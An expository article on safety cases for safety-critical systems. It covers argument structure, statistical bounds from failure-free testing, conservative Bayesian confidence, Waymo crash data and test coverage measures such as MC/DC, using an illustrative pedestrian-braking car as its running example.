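# Turning safety-case evidence into numbers and logical formulas that a machine can check

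## What a safety case contains and which parts a machine can check

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Makers of aircraft, railway equipment, medical devices and cars write safety cases, and regulators or independent assessors read them before the system goes into service. The broader term "assurance case" also covers arguments about security and other properties.

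In older practice, producing the tests and documents listed in a standard counted as assurance by itself. DO-178C, the guideline for software on commercial aircraft, still works this way. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) points out that the guideline sets 71 objectives for the most critical software but gives no explicit reason why meeting them is enough. In a safety case, the developer has to write that reason down, and a program can check parts of it if its form is regular enough.

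### Claims, steps, evidence and doubts

A safety case is built from claims, which are statements about the system or its surroundings that are either true or false. The field's vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines a claim more strictly. It must set limits on the value of a clearly defined property, and on the uncertainty about that value, for a given period and under given conditions, so "the brakes are good" would not qualify.

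The whole case supports one top claim. An argument step supports a parent claim with one or more subclaims, which may have subclaims of their own. Evidence such as test results, inspections, simulations and audits supports the lowest subclaims. Many steps also need a sideclaim, which states the conditions under which the step holds. If a developer argues that a system is safe because it handles every hazard on a list, the sideclaim is that the list is complete.

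A defeater is a specific doubt that, if upheld, would undermine a claim or an argument step. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), a proposal for more rigorous assurance cases, describes two kinds. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the support for a claim. For example, if engineers validated their test oracle (whatever decides whether the system passed a test) against the previous version of the system and the requirements have since changed, the validation gives an assessor little evidence about the present version. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to search for defeaters as methodically as they search for hazards, and to record both.

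Engineers usually draw the argument as a diagram, in one of two notations. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) comes from the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) uses rectangles for claims ("goals"), parallelograms for explanations of the reasoning ("strategies") and circles for pointers to evidence ("solutions"). Solid-headed arrows run from a claim down to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed ones lead to context and assumptions. The rules forbid loops, so no claim can support itself. Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), from the consultancy Adelard, uses other shapes, and its arrows point up from evidence to claim. Rushby thinks these differences matter less than the fact that CAE users write long justifications for each argument step, while GSN users rely more on the diagram.

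An argument written in either notation can still be bad. A drawing tool can reject a loop in a GSN diagram, but SCSC warns that using the notation does not establish that the argument is true. Rushby also complains that both notations leave some of their meaning undefined, or leave it to whichever tool the author uses. In 2015, GSN's users were still debating what a context box meant. Somebody has to decide what the symbols mean before a program can check more than a diagram's layout.

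### Why people want automatic checking

Safety cases are hard to review, most obviously because of their size. The safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and cite nearly 400 other documents, according to earlier work by Maksimov and colleagues cited in *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025). Reviewers have to find the argument in all this material before they can judge it, and some may check only the presentation.

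In *Formalism in Safety Cases*, Rushby (2010) asks how likely a human reviewer would be to notice if a sound safety case were altered slightly so that it was no longer sound. Other researchers had already found flawed reasoning in several cases, and one experienced practitioner told Rushby that where safety culture was weak, authorities would accept almost any safety case after probing a few minor details. Much of a review is judgement, so two reviewers may not find the same flaws. Rushby conceded not knowing whether bad logic was a real threat outside small examples.

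Designs also change. If a developer retrains a learned component after testing it, the test report covers a version that is no longer in the product, and someone has to find every page of the safety case that relied on the report.

Rushby proposes that a program check whatever reduces to calculation, so that expert reviewers can spend their time on the rest. This looked feasible because the arguments in safety cases are large but simple.

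### A car that brakes for pedestrians

Our example is an invented car that must brake by itself for a pedestrian in its path, and all its figures are illustrative. A learned detector, a neural network trained on images, picks out pedestrians from a camera. Controller software turns a detection into a brake command, and two brake circuits carry it out. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the learned part of a similar system, a pedestrian emergency brake that runs in a simulator. The case is large even though the operating conditions were kept to a minimum, and the process it follows calls for 34 items of evidence.

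Eight claims are enough to sketch the safety case. A "demand" here means that a pedestrian appears in the car's path at least 25 metres ahead while the car is travelling at no more than 50 km/h.

| Claim | Content | Support |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | The emergency brake is safe enough for town traffic at up to 50 km/h (top claim) | C2 and C3, with C4 as sideclaim |
| C2 | The car fails to stop short of the pedestrian at most twice in 10,000 demands | C5, C6 and C8 |
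| C3 | The car brakes hard on a clear road at most once in 100,000 km | None yet |
| C4 | Missed braking and needless braking are the only hazards | Hazard evidence: the record of a hazard analysis |
| C5 | The detector fails to report the pedestrian within 0.5 seconds at most once in 10,000 demands | Test evidence: 30,000 trial demands without a miss |
| C6 | The controller commands full braking within 0.1 seconds of every detection | C7, and performance evidence: a longest measured delay of 0.08 seconds |
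| C7 | The tests exercised everything the controller can do | Coverage evidence: a report that the tests took every branch in the code |
| C8 | Both brake circuits fail to deliver full force at most once in 10,000 demands | The brake supplier's own safety case |

A program can help answer three questions about this case: whether the records support the claims based on them, whether the top claim follows from the claims below it, and how much confidence the result deserves. The three questions need different kinds of input.

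### Do the records support the claims?

*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses two claims to bring evidence into an argument. The measured claim records what the evidence is, for instance that the detector met 30,000 trial demands and missed none. The useful claim states what people take the evidence to show about safety, in this case C5.

Programs are good at checking measured claims. They can count the entries in a test log, confirm that the software version in the log is the one in the car, and compare 0.08 with 0.1. But the claims must be worded carefully. In their 2020 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a case that rests on the claim that a system "passed N tests". They point out that almost any system will eventually do this if failures are ignored, so they revise the claim to say that the system handled N demands in succession without failure, and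 that no other failures occurred. A program that only counted passes would have accepted the original claim even if the system had also failed tests.

Moving from the measured claim to C5 requires the lowest failure rate that 30,000 failure-free demands can support. We can calculate this rate statistically, but the result is valid only if the trials resemble real traffic, which we can't establish by checking the log.

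Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the danger with an example from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to armour its planes. The statistician Abraham Wald concluded that the engines needed the armour, even though examiners had counted fewer bullet holes there (1.11 per square foot) than on the fuselage (1.73). The examiners had seen only the planes that came home, and Wald inferred that planes with heavy engine damage had not. The counts were accurate, so a program checking them would have found nothing wrong. Evidence for the emergency brake would omit failures in the same way if engineers gathered their 30,000 demands from the car's own log of detections, because the log excludes the pedestrians whom the detector missed.

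### Does the top claim follow?

An argument step is deductive if the truth of the subclaims guarantees the truth of the parent, and inductive if it only makes the parent likely. The step to C6 is inductive. A longest measured delay of 0.08 seconds suggests that the controller will always respond within 0.1, but the next delay could be 0.12. The step to C1 is deductive, provided that "safe enough" means keeping every hazard within its agreed limit. Its form is

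(C2 ∧ C3 ∧ C4) → C1

where ∧ stands for "and" and → for "implies". Without C4 the formula fails, because a hazard that nobody listed could still make the car unsafe. No number helps with this question. The program needs a formula.

An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also true. Suppose the brake releases as soon as the car has stopped, and the car rolls into a pedestrian who has fallen in front of it. This is a third hazard, so C4 is false. The argument for C1 is still valid but not sound.

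A program can confirm that an argument is valid without interpreting terms such as "pedestrian". Clarissa/ASCE, the toolset for Assurance 2.0, treats each claim as a unit and does not interpret its contents. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, it checks that the argument forms one connected graph with a single top claim, and that every branch ends in evidence, a declared assumption or another accepted stopping point. The brake's case fails this structural check because C3 has no support. People judge whether each step holds. Anyone who doubts a step can attach a defeater to it. Until someone refutes the defeater, the program marks the affected claim, and every claim that depends on it, as unsupported.

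Treating claims as sealed sentences can hide a gap, as it does in the step to C2. The failure rates add up correctly: one in 10,000 for the detector plus one in 10,000 for the brake circuits gives at most two in 10,000, even if the failures are related. But the stopping distance depends on the road surface, which the table doesn't mention. At 50 km/h a car covers about 8.3 metres in the 0.6 seconds that C5 and C6 allow. If full braking slows it by 8 metres per second every second, it needs another 12.1 metres and stops after 20.4, before reaching the pedestrian. On a wet road where braking slows it by only 5 metres per second every second, it needs 27.6 metres in total and hits the pedestrian. A structural check passes this step, and a tired reviewer might too. Rewriting the claims as formulas about speeds, times and distances exposes the gap, and adding a sideclaim about grip closes it.

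Opinion has changed on how far to insist on deduction. In 2015 Rushby described the assurance case as an inductive argument, since nobody can prove unequivocally that a system will do no harm. In 2020 Bloomfield and Rushby wanted steps to be inductive only where strictly necessary, and by 2024 they held that an inductive step is either fallacious or missing a subclaim. SCSC already reads GSN's arrows strictly, to mean that the subclaims are sufficient to establish the parent claim, although the steps people write are often weaker.

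Adding a sideclaim to make a step deductive moves the doubt into a sentence that a reviewer can challenge, but doesn't remove any of it. C4 is still only as good as the hazard analysis behind it. The sideclaim does help automatic checking, because a program can then test the step by the ordinary rules of logic while people debate the premises.

### How much confidence does the result deserve?

Nobody knows for certain that C4 or C5 is true, and in a valid argument that uncertainty carries up to the claims they support. It is natural to express it as a number. Confidence is an assessor's probability that a claim is true, and doubt is one minus confidence. Probability here means degree of belief. An assessor can be 90% sure that the hazard list is complete, even though the list either is or isn't complete and there are no repeated trials in which it is complete 90% of the time. In *Quantifying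 Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) ask how much confidence an argument provides and how much a decision requires. Software can help calculate how much the argument provides, but how much the decision requires depends on what is at stake, and a person has to be accountable for that judgement.

Confidence in a claim is different from a probability stated in the claim. "Fails at most once in 10,000 demands" describes the detector and the traffic it meets, and it is true or false regardless of what anyone believes. An assessor who has read the test report may be 95% confident that it is true. Another 10,000 trials without a failure would raise that confidence without changing the detector. Retraining would change the detector and make the old trials doubtful evidence. C6 contains no probability, since it covers every detection, but an assessor might still be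 only 99% sure that it is true.

Confusing the two can be expensive. Suppose the assessor is 95% confident in C5 and knows nothing about the detector's failure rate if C5 is false. In the worst case the detector then fails every time, and the probability that it fails on the next demand could be as high as

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.05

or one in 20. Someone who remembered only the "one in 10,000" would be out by a factor of 500.

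Some claims include both figures. In Bloomfield and Rushby's statistical testing example, the top claim gives a probability of failure on demand and the confidence that the testing supports. That confidence accounts only for the chance that a worse system would have passed the same number of trials. It does not account for a wrong test oracle or badly run trials, which Bloomfield and Rushby address in a separate branch of the case. An assessor who reads "95% confidence" in a test report should therefore usually be less than 95% sure of the claim.

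## From test results to a bound on the failure rate

Claim C5 in the brake's safety case is that the detector misses a pedestrian at most once in 10,000 demands. The evidence is 30,000 trial demands without a miss, and a short calculation connects the two.

Suppose the detector misses each pedestrian with the same probability p, whatever happened on the other demands. It gets through one demand with probability 1 − p, and through n demands in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long clean run would take a lot of luck. Engineers decide how much luck to allow for, a probability α that is usually 5%, and rule out every p that would have made the clean run less likely than that. To rule out all rates above p, they need

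(1 − p)^n ≤ α

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p). For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, and for α = 0.05, −ln α is 2.996, so n is about 3/p. Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most one in 10,000 takes 29,956 demands, so the 30,000 were only just enough. For 99% confidence, the engineers would need about 46,000.

If the detector does miss someone, the engineers must add up the probabilities of every result at least as good as the one they saw. After k misses the condition becomes

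Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(n−i) ≤ α

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n demands failed. The cost of a miss is considerable:

| Misses | Bound after 30,000 demands (95%) | Demands needed to support C5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 6,300 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 1 in 4,800 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,900 | 77,500 |

These figures hold only if the engineers fixed the length of the test beforehand. Suppose they planned 30,000 demands, saw one miss and extended the test to 47,400. A detector whose miss rate is exactly one pedestrian in 10,000 could then pass either by having no misses in the first 30,000 demands (a 5.0% chance) or by having one miss there and none in the other 17,400 (2.6%). The risk of accepting it is 7.6%, although the report would give 5%. A program can't detect this error from the final totals alone. It also needs a test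 plan dated before the first demand.

### Rates too low to test

The rule n ≈ 3/p requires impractically long tests when failures must be very rare. An often-quoted requirement for critical equipment on civil aircraft is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Demonstrating this would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years on one test rig. The requirement is reasonable, though. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) calculates that even this rate still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

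Testing many copies of a system at once shortens the expected wait for a first failure. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. The expected wait with one copy is over a million years. Testing 10,000 copies would cut this to 114 years, but few developers of such expensive systems can afford to test more than ten.

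The other shortcut is a reliability growth model, which extrapolates from how much a program improves as programmers remove bugs. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

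Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. Emergency systems resemble this case more than flight controls do, because demands on them are rare and engineers can stage or simulate many in a day. Testing the brake on 30,000 demands is therefore practical.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit with a different argument. They imagined an observer who has no initial opinion about a program and then sees it run for some period without failure. The observer should give even odds that it will run for the same period again without failure. Even odds of a billion more failure-free hours would therefore require a billion hours of failure-free testing. Anyone who expects a million failure-free hours after testing for only 1,000 must already have believed, before the test, that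 the program could run that long.

*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) objects to readings of the earlier work that set a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. The intended point was that the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its developers can pay for. By 2011, cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and the main doubt, according to the paper, had become whether the test equipment and the test oracle were trustworthy.

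The best-known calculation for self-driving cars is in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car's death rate is no higher, its developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. More common harms can be tested in fewer miles. Human drivers were involved in 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a developer could show that its car does no worse with about 4 million injury-free miles.

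### Adding what the assessor already believes

The 95% in these calculations is not yet an assessor's confidence in C5. To get that, the assessor has to use Bayes' theorem, which needs a prior, a distribution of belief over the possible failure rates before the test.

A uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, gives almost the same answer as the classical formula. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, found that the required mileage differs by one mile. But an assessor with a uniform prior would have to think, before any testing, that the detector is as likely as not to miss more than half of all pedestrians, and nobody would put such a detector in a car. Other priors are just as hard to defend, and the choice of prior has a large effect on the result when a test produces few or no failures.

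Strigini, Bishop, Zhao and others developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this choice. In Zhao and colleagues' version, the assessor states only two things about the unknown failure rate. The first is that the rate meets an engineering goal ε with probability θ. The verification of a simple backup system, or the record of similar products, might support θ. The second is that the rate can't be below some tiny limit, since even a car with perfect software can burst a tyre.

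Infinitely many priors fit these two statements. Zhao and colleagues proved which one leaves the least confidence in a claim that the rate is at most p. After a test without failures, the worst case concentrates all the belief at two points. The share θ sits exactly at ε, the worst rate that still meets the goal, where a clean run is least likely. The remaining 1 − θ sits just above p, the best rate that still breaks the claim, where a clean run is most likely. The test then separates good systems from bad ones as weakly as the assessor's beliefs permit, and the confidence is

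θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Any other prior that fits the two statements gives at least this much. The assessor only has to admit having no grounds for ruling out the worst case, and does not have to believe it.

In the published example, a company aims to make its cars 100 times safer than human drivers and wants to claim with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe as humans. An assessor who starts out 90% sure that the company met its goal needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. One who starts out 10% sure needs 476 million. Neither can use miles without a death, however many, to claim a death rate below the goal, because neither starts with any belief about how far below the goal the rate might be.

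The same formula applies to the brake. Suppose, for illustration, that the goal is one miss in a million demands. After 30,000 demands without a miss, an assessor who began 90% sure that the brake met the goal can be 99.4% confident in C5, while one who began 10% sure reaches only 68%. A program can do this arithmetic correctly for both assessors, but it can't determine which had better reasons for their starting confidence.

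A miss increases the amount of testing needed much more here than in the classical calculation. After a miss, the worst case moves the share θ from the goal down to the lower limit, where a miss would have been extremely unlikely. With 90% initial belief and an illustrative lower limit of one in 100 million, the engineers would need about 100,000 demands in total to support C5 after one miss, compared with 47,400 in the table. The lower limit had no effect on a clean test, but it strongly affects the result after a miss, so somebody has to justify it.

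Recording failures in too little detail can also make the result too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that either allows a self-driving car's planned movement or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. Suppose the assessor has a lower limit for the total failure rate but none for the rate of each type. If the log records even one failure as a missed danger, the worst-case confidence drops to zero, because the assessor's beliefs allow for a good monitor that never fails in that way. If the log records the same failure without its type, the worst-case confidence is positive. When there are no failures, recording the type makes no difference.

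Salako and Muhammad also describe how Bishop and colleagues use conservative bounds to plan a staged release. Early deployment exposes few people to risk, and safe driving during that stage supports stronger predictions for the next one.

### Dividing the inputs into cells

All the methods so far treat a demand as a demand, whether it came on a clear afternoon or a wet night. Other researchers divide the inputs into small regions, or cells, and estimate the failure rate in each. The overall rate is then

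λ = Σ wᵢ λᵢ

where wᵢ is the probability that an input in use falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the component gets an input from that cell wrong. The weights come from the operating profile, the list of situations that a system meets in use and how often each occurs.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) sets out the method in four steps. The assessor first chooses cells small enough that every input in a cell should have the same correct label. This assumes that inputs with different labels are always some minimum distance apart. The assessor then estimates the weights from data on real use, and tests each cell by sampling inputs from it. Finally, the assessor combines the estimates and carries their uncertainty through to the total.

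Here is the idea with three very coarse cells and illustrative figures for the detector:

| Conditions | Share of demands | Miss rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 80% | 2 in 100,000 | 1.6 in 100,000 |
| Dusk | 15% | 10 in 100,000 | 1.5 in 100,000 |
| Wet night | 5% | 100 in 100,000 | 5.0 in 100,000 |

The total is 8.1 misses in 100,000 demands, which satisfies C5. If the same car is sold in a town where wet nights account for 10% of demands and daylight for 75%, the total rises to 13 in 100,000 and C5 is false there, although the detector is the same. A single count over all demands would not have shown this. Dividing the demands by condition also lets engineers concentrate their tests on wet nights, where misses are more common, and correct for the imbalance afterwards.

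Real cells are far smaller, and there are too many to test them all. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021), which presents an earlier version of the method, uses 250 × 250 cells, or 62,500, for a running example with only two input dimensions. At 250 divisions per dimension, a greyscale image of ten pixels would have about 10²⁴ cells. The paper proposes testing cells in descending order of weight until the combined weight of those tested passes a threshold.

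That is a sensible way to estimate typical performance but is awkward for safety. If the untested cells hold 1% of the weight and nobody knows anything about them, they could raise the total failure rate by as much as one in 100, a hundred times what C5 allows. To support C5 without assumptions about the untested cells, the engineers would have to keep their combined weight below one in 10,000. The same paper lists building an accurate profile for high-dimensional inputs as one of the method's inherent difficulties. For a camera, then, the formula is mainly useful for showing an auditor which weights the claim depends on.

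### What 271 million driverless miles support

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, publishes the largest set of results of this kind. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. The company estimates a rate of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, after adjusting for where its cars drive and for crashes not reported to the police. Waymo's rate is 82% lower than that estimate, and its rate of crashes with a serious injury or a death is 95% lower than the human one.

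The formula for k failures applies to the second figure. The published rates imply three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles, whereas the human rate of 0.21 per million miles predicts about 58. Three crashes over that distance give a 95% upper bound of about 0.03 per million miles, roughly a seventh of the human rate. This is strong evidence that, over the period as a whole, Waymo's cars had fewer serious crashes than the average driver on similar streets.

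Waymo's mileage is now almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that doesn't by itself establish their bound on the death rate. Their figure requires a run without any deaths, by a car that doesn't change, on roads like those behind the national death rate. Waymo does not report deaths as a separate category, because it considers the mileage too small for a statistically significant result. Its comparison leaves out freeways, and none of its cities gets much snow. The comparison also pools the miles from every software release, so it doesn't establish a failure rate for the current release or the next one. Waymo uses a separate safety case to decide whether a release is "safe enough", and uses the crash data to check that process after deployment.

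Results also depend on which events count as failures. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxi Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo. The institute counted police-reportable crashes over about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 68% fewer than for human drivers overall, but a higher rate in Austin. Waymo's own figures show an 84% reduction in Austin, but the two results can both be right because Waymo counted injury crashes over a longer period.

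Waymo lets anyone download its crash list and mileage, so a program can recompute every rate, but these data would not help with C5. They include seven crashes that injured pedestrians, but miles are a poor substitute for demands. Nobody has published how often a pedestrian stepped in front of the cars, or how often the detector reacted slowly but the car still stopped in time.

### Four assumptions behind the count

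Every bound in this section assumes independent tests, a representative operating profile, a correct test oracle and an unchanged system. A program can check some of these assumptions.

If the 30,000 trial demands were 3,000 street crossings, each replayed ten times with slightly different lighting, the engineers would have little more than 3,000 independent results, enough for a bound of one in 1,000. A program can search for near-duplicate recordings and for demands that came from the same drive, but it can't determine whether failures tend to cluster if the test produced none. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) replaces the assumption of independence with a model in which a failure can change the chance that the next run fails, and the assessor states how likely dependence is in each direction. Salako and Muhammad recommend checking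 how far a conclusion shifts under such a model, since they consider independence "only approximate, at best" for a monitor that makes decisions in quick succession.

It is harder to check that the tests represent real operation. Littlewood and Strigini stress that reliability belongs to a product in a particular environment, and they knew of no way to convert a figure from one environment to another. Given a written operating profile, a program can compare it with the speeds, light levels and weather in the test log and report any mismatch. Someone still has to decide what goes into the profile. If it omits umbrellas, for example, the comparison won't reveal that no pedestrian in the tests carried one. Scenario coverage can show that the tests included some wet nights, but the bound also requires wet nights to be as common in the tests as in operation.

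An imperfect oracle makes a system look better than it is. If the oracle overlooks half of the detector's misses, 30,000 apparently clean demands support a bound of only one in 5,000. If two people label the same recordings, a program can count their disagreements but can't find the mistakes they share. For some outputs, nobody can observe the right answer. When a monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. Assessors have to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise, usually in a simulator. Salako and Muhammad's model leaves out errors in that reconstruction. Waymo's serious-injury count has a simpler gap because it relies on police reports, and the company marks a crash as "unknown" if it can't obtain the report in time.

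A change to the system is the easiest thing to check for, at least on the surface. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires the tests behind a reliability claim to use the same software version as the claim. A program can confirm that the versions match, but it can't determine how much an update matters. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) warns that even small changes to a system can alter its behaviour enough to make earlier results unrepresentative. Discarding all earlier results after every update would be safe but very expensive.

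Zhao and colleagues calculated how many miles version B must drive without a death after version A has driven the 69 million that its claim required. The number depends on how certain the assessor is that B is no worse than A. If the assessor is completely certain, B needs no further miles. At 99% certainty, it needs another 19 million. At 80%, it needs 170 million, more than A did, because the assessor was 90% sure that A met the goal and has no such direct belief about B.

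## What a test coverage figure measures and what it shows

Claim C7 in the brake's safety case is that the tests exercised everything the controller can do. Its evidence is a report that they took every branch in the code. Coverage figures of this kind share one formula:

coverage = targets the tests reached / all targets

Coverage measures differ in what they count. Statement coverage counts the executable statements that the tests ran. Branch coverage, also called decision coverage, counts the decision outcomes that the tests produced, so each "if" has two outcomes to cover, true and false. For the line "if a pedestrian is ahead, brake", one test with a pedestrian runs every statement, but full branch coverage also needs a test without one.

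A decision may combine several conditions, which are true-or-false parts that can't be split further. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the controller brakes fully when

(A and B) or C

where A means that the detector reports a pedestrian, B that the pedestrian is in the car's path, and C that the driver stamps on the pedal. The three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

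| Test | A | B | C | Full braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A and have different outcomes, which proves that A independently affects the outcome. Tests 1 and 3 do the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 do the same for C. A decision with n conditions usually needs n + 1 tests, so ten conditions need about 11 tests, compared with 1,024 for every combination.

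Tests 1 and 2 are enough for branch coverage, but a program that mistakenly left out B and used "A or C" would also pass them. A car running that program would brake for people standing on the pavement, a mistake that test 3 catches.

DO-178C requires MC/DC for level A software, whose failure could cause the loss of the aircraft. It requires branch coverage for level B and statement coverage for level C. Developers must write the tests from the requirements and then measure the coverage those tests achieve, so a gap in coverage may point to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that no requirement calls for.

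MC/DC can also miss faults. If the programmer misplaced the brackets and wrote "A and (B or C)", the car would ignore the pedal unless the detector had seen a pedestrian. The faulty code would still pass all four tests, and the tests would achieve full MC/DC on it. Changing test 4 so that A is false and B and C are both true would expose the fault, but either set of four tests satisfies MC/DC for the intended decision.

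### From "MC/DC achieved" to "no unreachable code"

Bloomfield and Rushby use coverage to illustrate the step from a measured claim, that requirements-based tests achieved MC/DC, to a useful one, that the software contains no unreachable code. Unreachable code, such as debugging code that the developers disabled but left in, is hazardous because a fault could make it run, with unpredictable results. If tests written from the requirements reached all the code, none of it is unreachable.

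This step needs a sideclaim, that the testers measured coverage on the executable code and not on the source. Compilers can add branches that the source doesn't have, and full coverage of the source leaves those unexamined. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate

confidence in useful claim = P(useful claim | measured claim) × confidence in sideclaim

With illustrative values of 0.98 and 0.90, the result is 0.88. Most of the doubt comes from the sideclaim, so checking how the coverage tool works would help more than extra tests.

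C7 is a much stronger claim than "no unreachable code", and branch coverage can't support it. Suppose the controller normally responds in 0.03 seconds, but two optional steps, such as rereading a blurred image, each add 0.05 seconds. One test triggers only the first step, and another triggers only the second. Together the tests cover all four branches, and the longest measured delay is 0.08 seconds, the same as in the brake's test report. But an image that triggers both steps takes 0.13 seconds, so C6, the claim that the controller always responds within 0.1 seconds, is false. To repair the argument, the engineers would have to replace C7 with a claim about combinations of branches and support it with a timing analysis.

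### How much a piece of evidence weighs

An assessor may be confident in a claim for reasons that have nothing to do with the evidence on the table. To separate the two, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend confirmation measures, which express how strongly the evidence supports the claim. One of them is due to I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who used it in wartime code-breaking:

Good(C, E) = log [P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C)]

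Here E is the evidence, C the claim and ¬C its negation. The measure is zero if the evidence is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, and negative if the evidence counts against the claim. It also equals the logarithm of the factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds that the claim is true.

Assessors who dislike inventing probabilities can answer in words. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest representative values of 0.9 for "confident", 0.5 for "neutral" and 0.01 for "very surprised". The judgements in this table are illustrative, and the logarithms are to base 10.

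| Evidence | Claim | Probability of evidence if claim is true | If claim is false | Good's measure | Confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MC/DC on executable code | No unreachable code | 0.9 | 0.01 | 1.95 | 99% |
| Reviewer's signature on a checklist | No unreachable code | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 64% |
| Full MC/DC on executable code | No dangerous fault | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 50% |

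A coverage report is strong evidence that the tests reached the branches it lists, but it does not show by itself that the code is free of dangerous faults, because tests can reach a faulty branch as easily as a correct one. To judge that second claim, an assessor also needs to know that the tests passed and how likely they would have been to pass if there were a dangerous fault. If the tests would catch 80% of dangerous faults, a clean result scores log₁₀(1/0.2), or 0.70. If they would catch only 20%, it scores 0.10. Coverage therefore matters to the second claim only to the extent that tests with higher coverage catch more of these faults.

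### Experiments on coverage and fault finding

In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), Inozemtseva and Holmes studied five Java programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines. They drew 31,000 random test suites (collections of tests) from tests written by the programs' developers, with 1,000 at each size from three tests upwards. A tool then made thousands of faulty copies of each program, called mutants, by making small changes such as reversing a condition. A suite detects a mutant if at least one test fails on it.

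Inozemtseva and Holmes found that test suites with higher coverage detected more mutants. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was between 0.79 and 0.95. But suites with more tests also have higher coverage. Among suites of equal size, the correlation was usually low to moderate. For one program, a date and time library, it fell from at least 0.80 to almost zero. It made little difference whether they measured statements, branches or a relative of MC/DC that requires every combination of conditions. They suggested that aviation's MC/DC rule might increase costs without improving quality.

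The experiment does not fully support that suggestion. DO-178C requires full coverage, but the random suites rarely reached very high coverage, and some earlier studies had found a benefit only near full coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes acknowledge that they could have missed this effect. They also had to assume that any mutant the developers' complete test suite missed was harmless, which excluded up to 35% of the mutants in one program. Bloomfield and Rushby take the opposite view of MC/DC. They expect an assessor to be less confident in a case that replaces MC/DC with branch coverage, though this is their judgement, not a measurement.

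In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) repeated the investigation with 101,123 tests written by language models. They gave 11 models, none newer than 2025, the code of 318 Java methods with known bugs, once in the buggy version and once in the repaired one. A suite detected the bug if at least one of its tests passed on the repaired code and failed on the buggy code.

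When the models wrote tests from the repaired code, models whose tests had higher average branch coverage also caught more bugs. The correlation across 13 model settings was 0.86, and it stayed the same when every suite had ten tests. But among suites written by the same model, correlations were typically below 0.2. When the models wrote tests from the buggy code, coverage was only weakly related to bug detection in every comparison.

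A test can raise coverage while requiring the wrong result. In one example, a method that compares two pieces of text should have returned "equal" whenever they contained the same characters, but a bug made it return "not equal" when the program stored them in different formats. A model given the buggy code wrote a test that required "not equal". The test ran the faulty line, raised the coverage and passed, but it would have failed once somebody fixed the bug.

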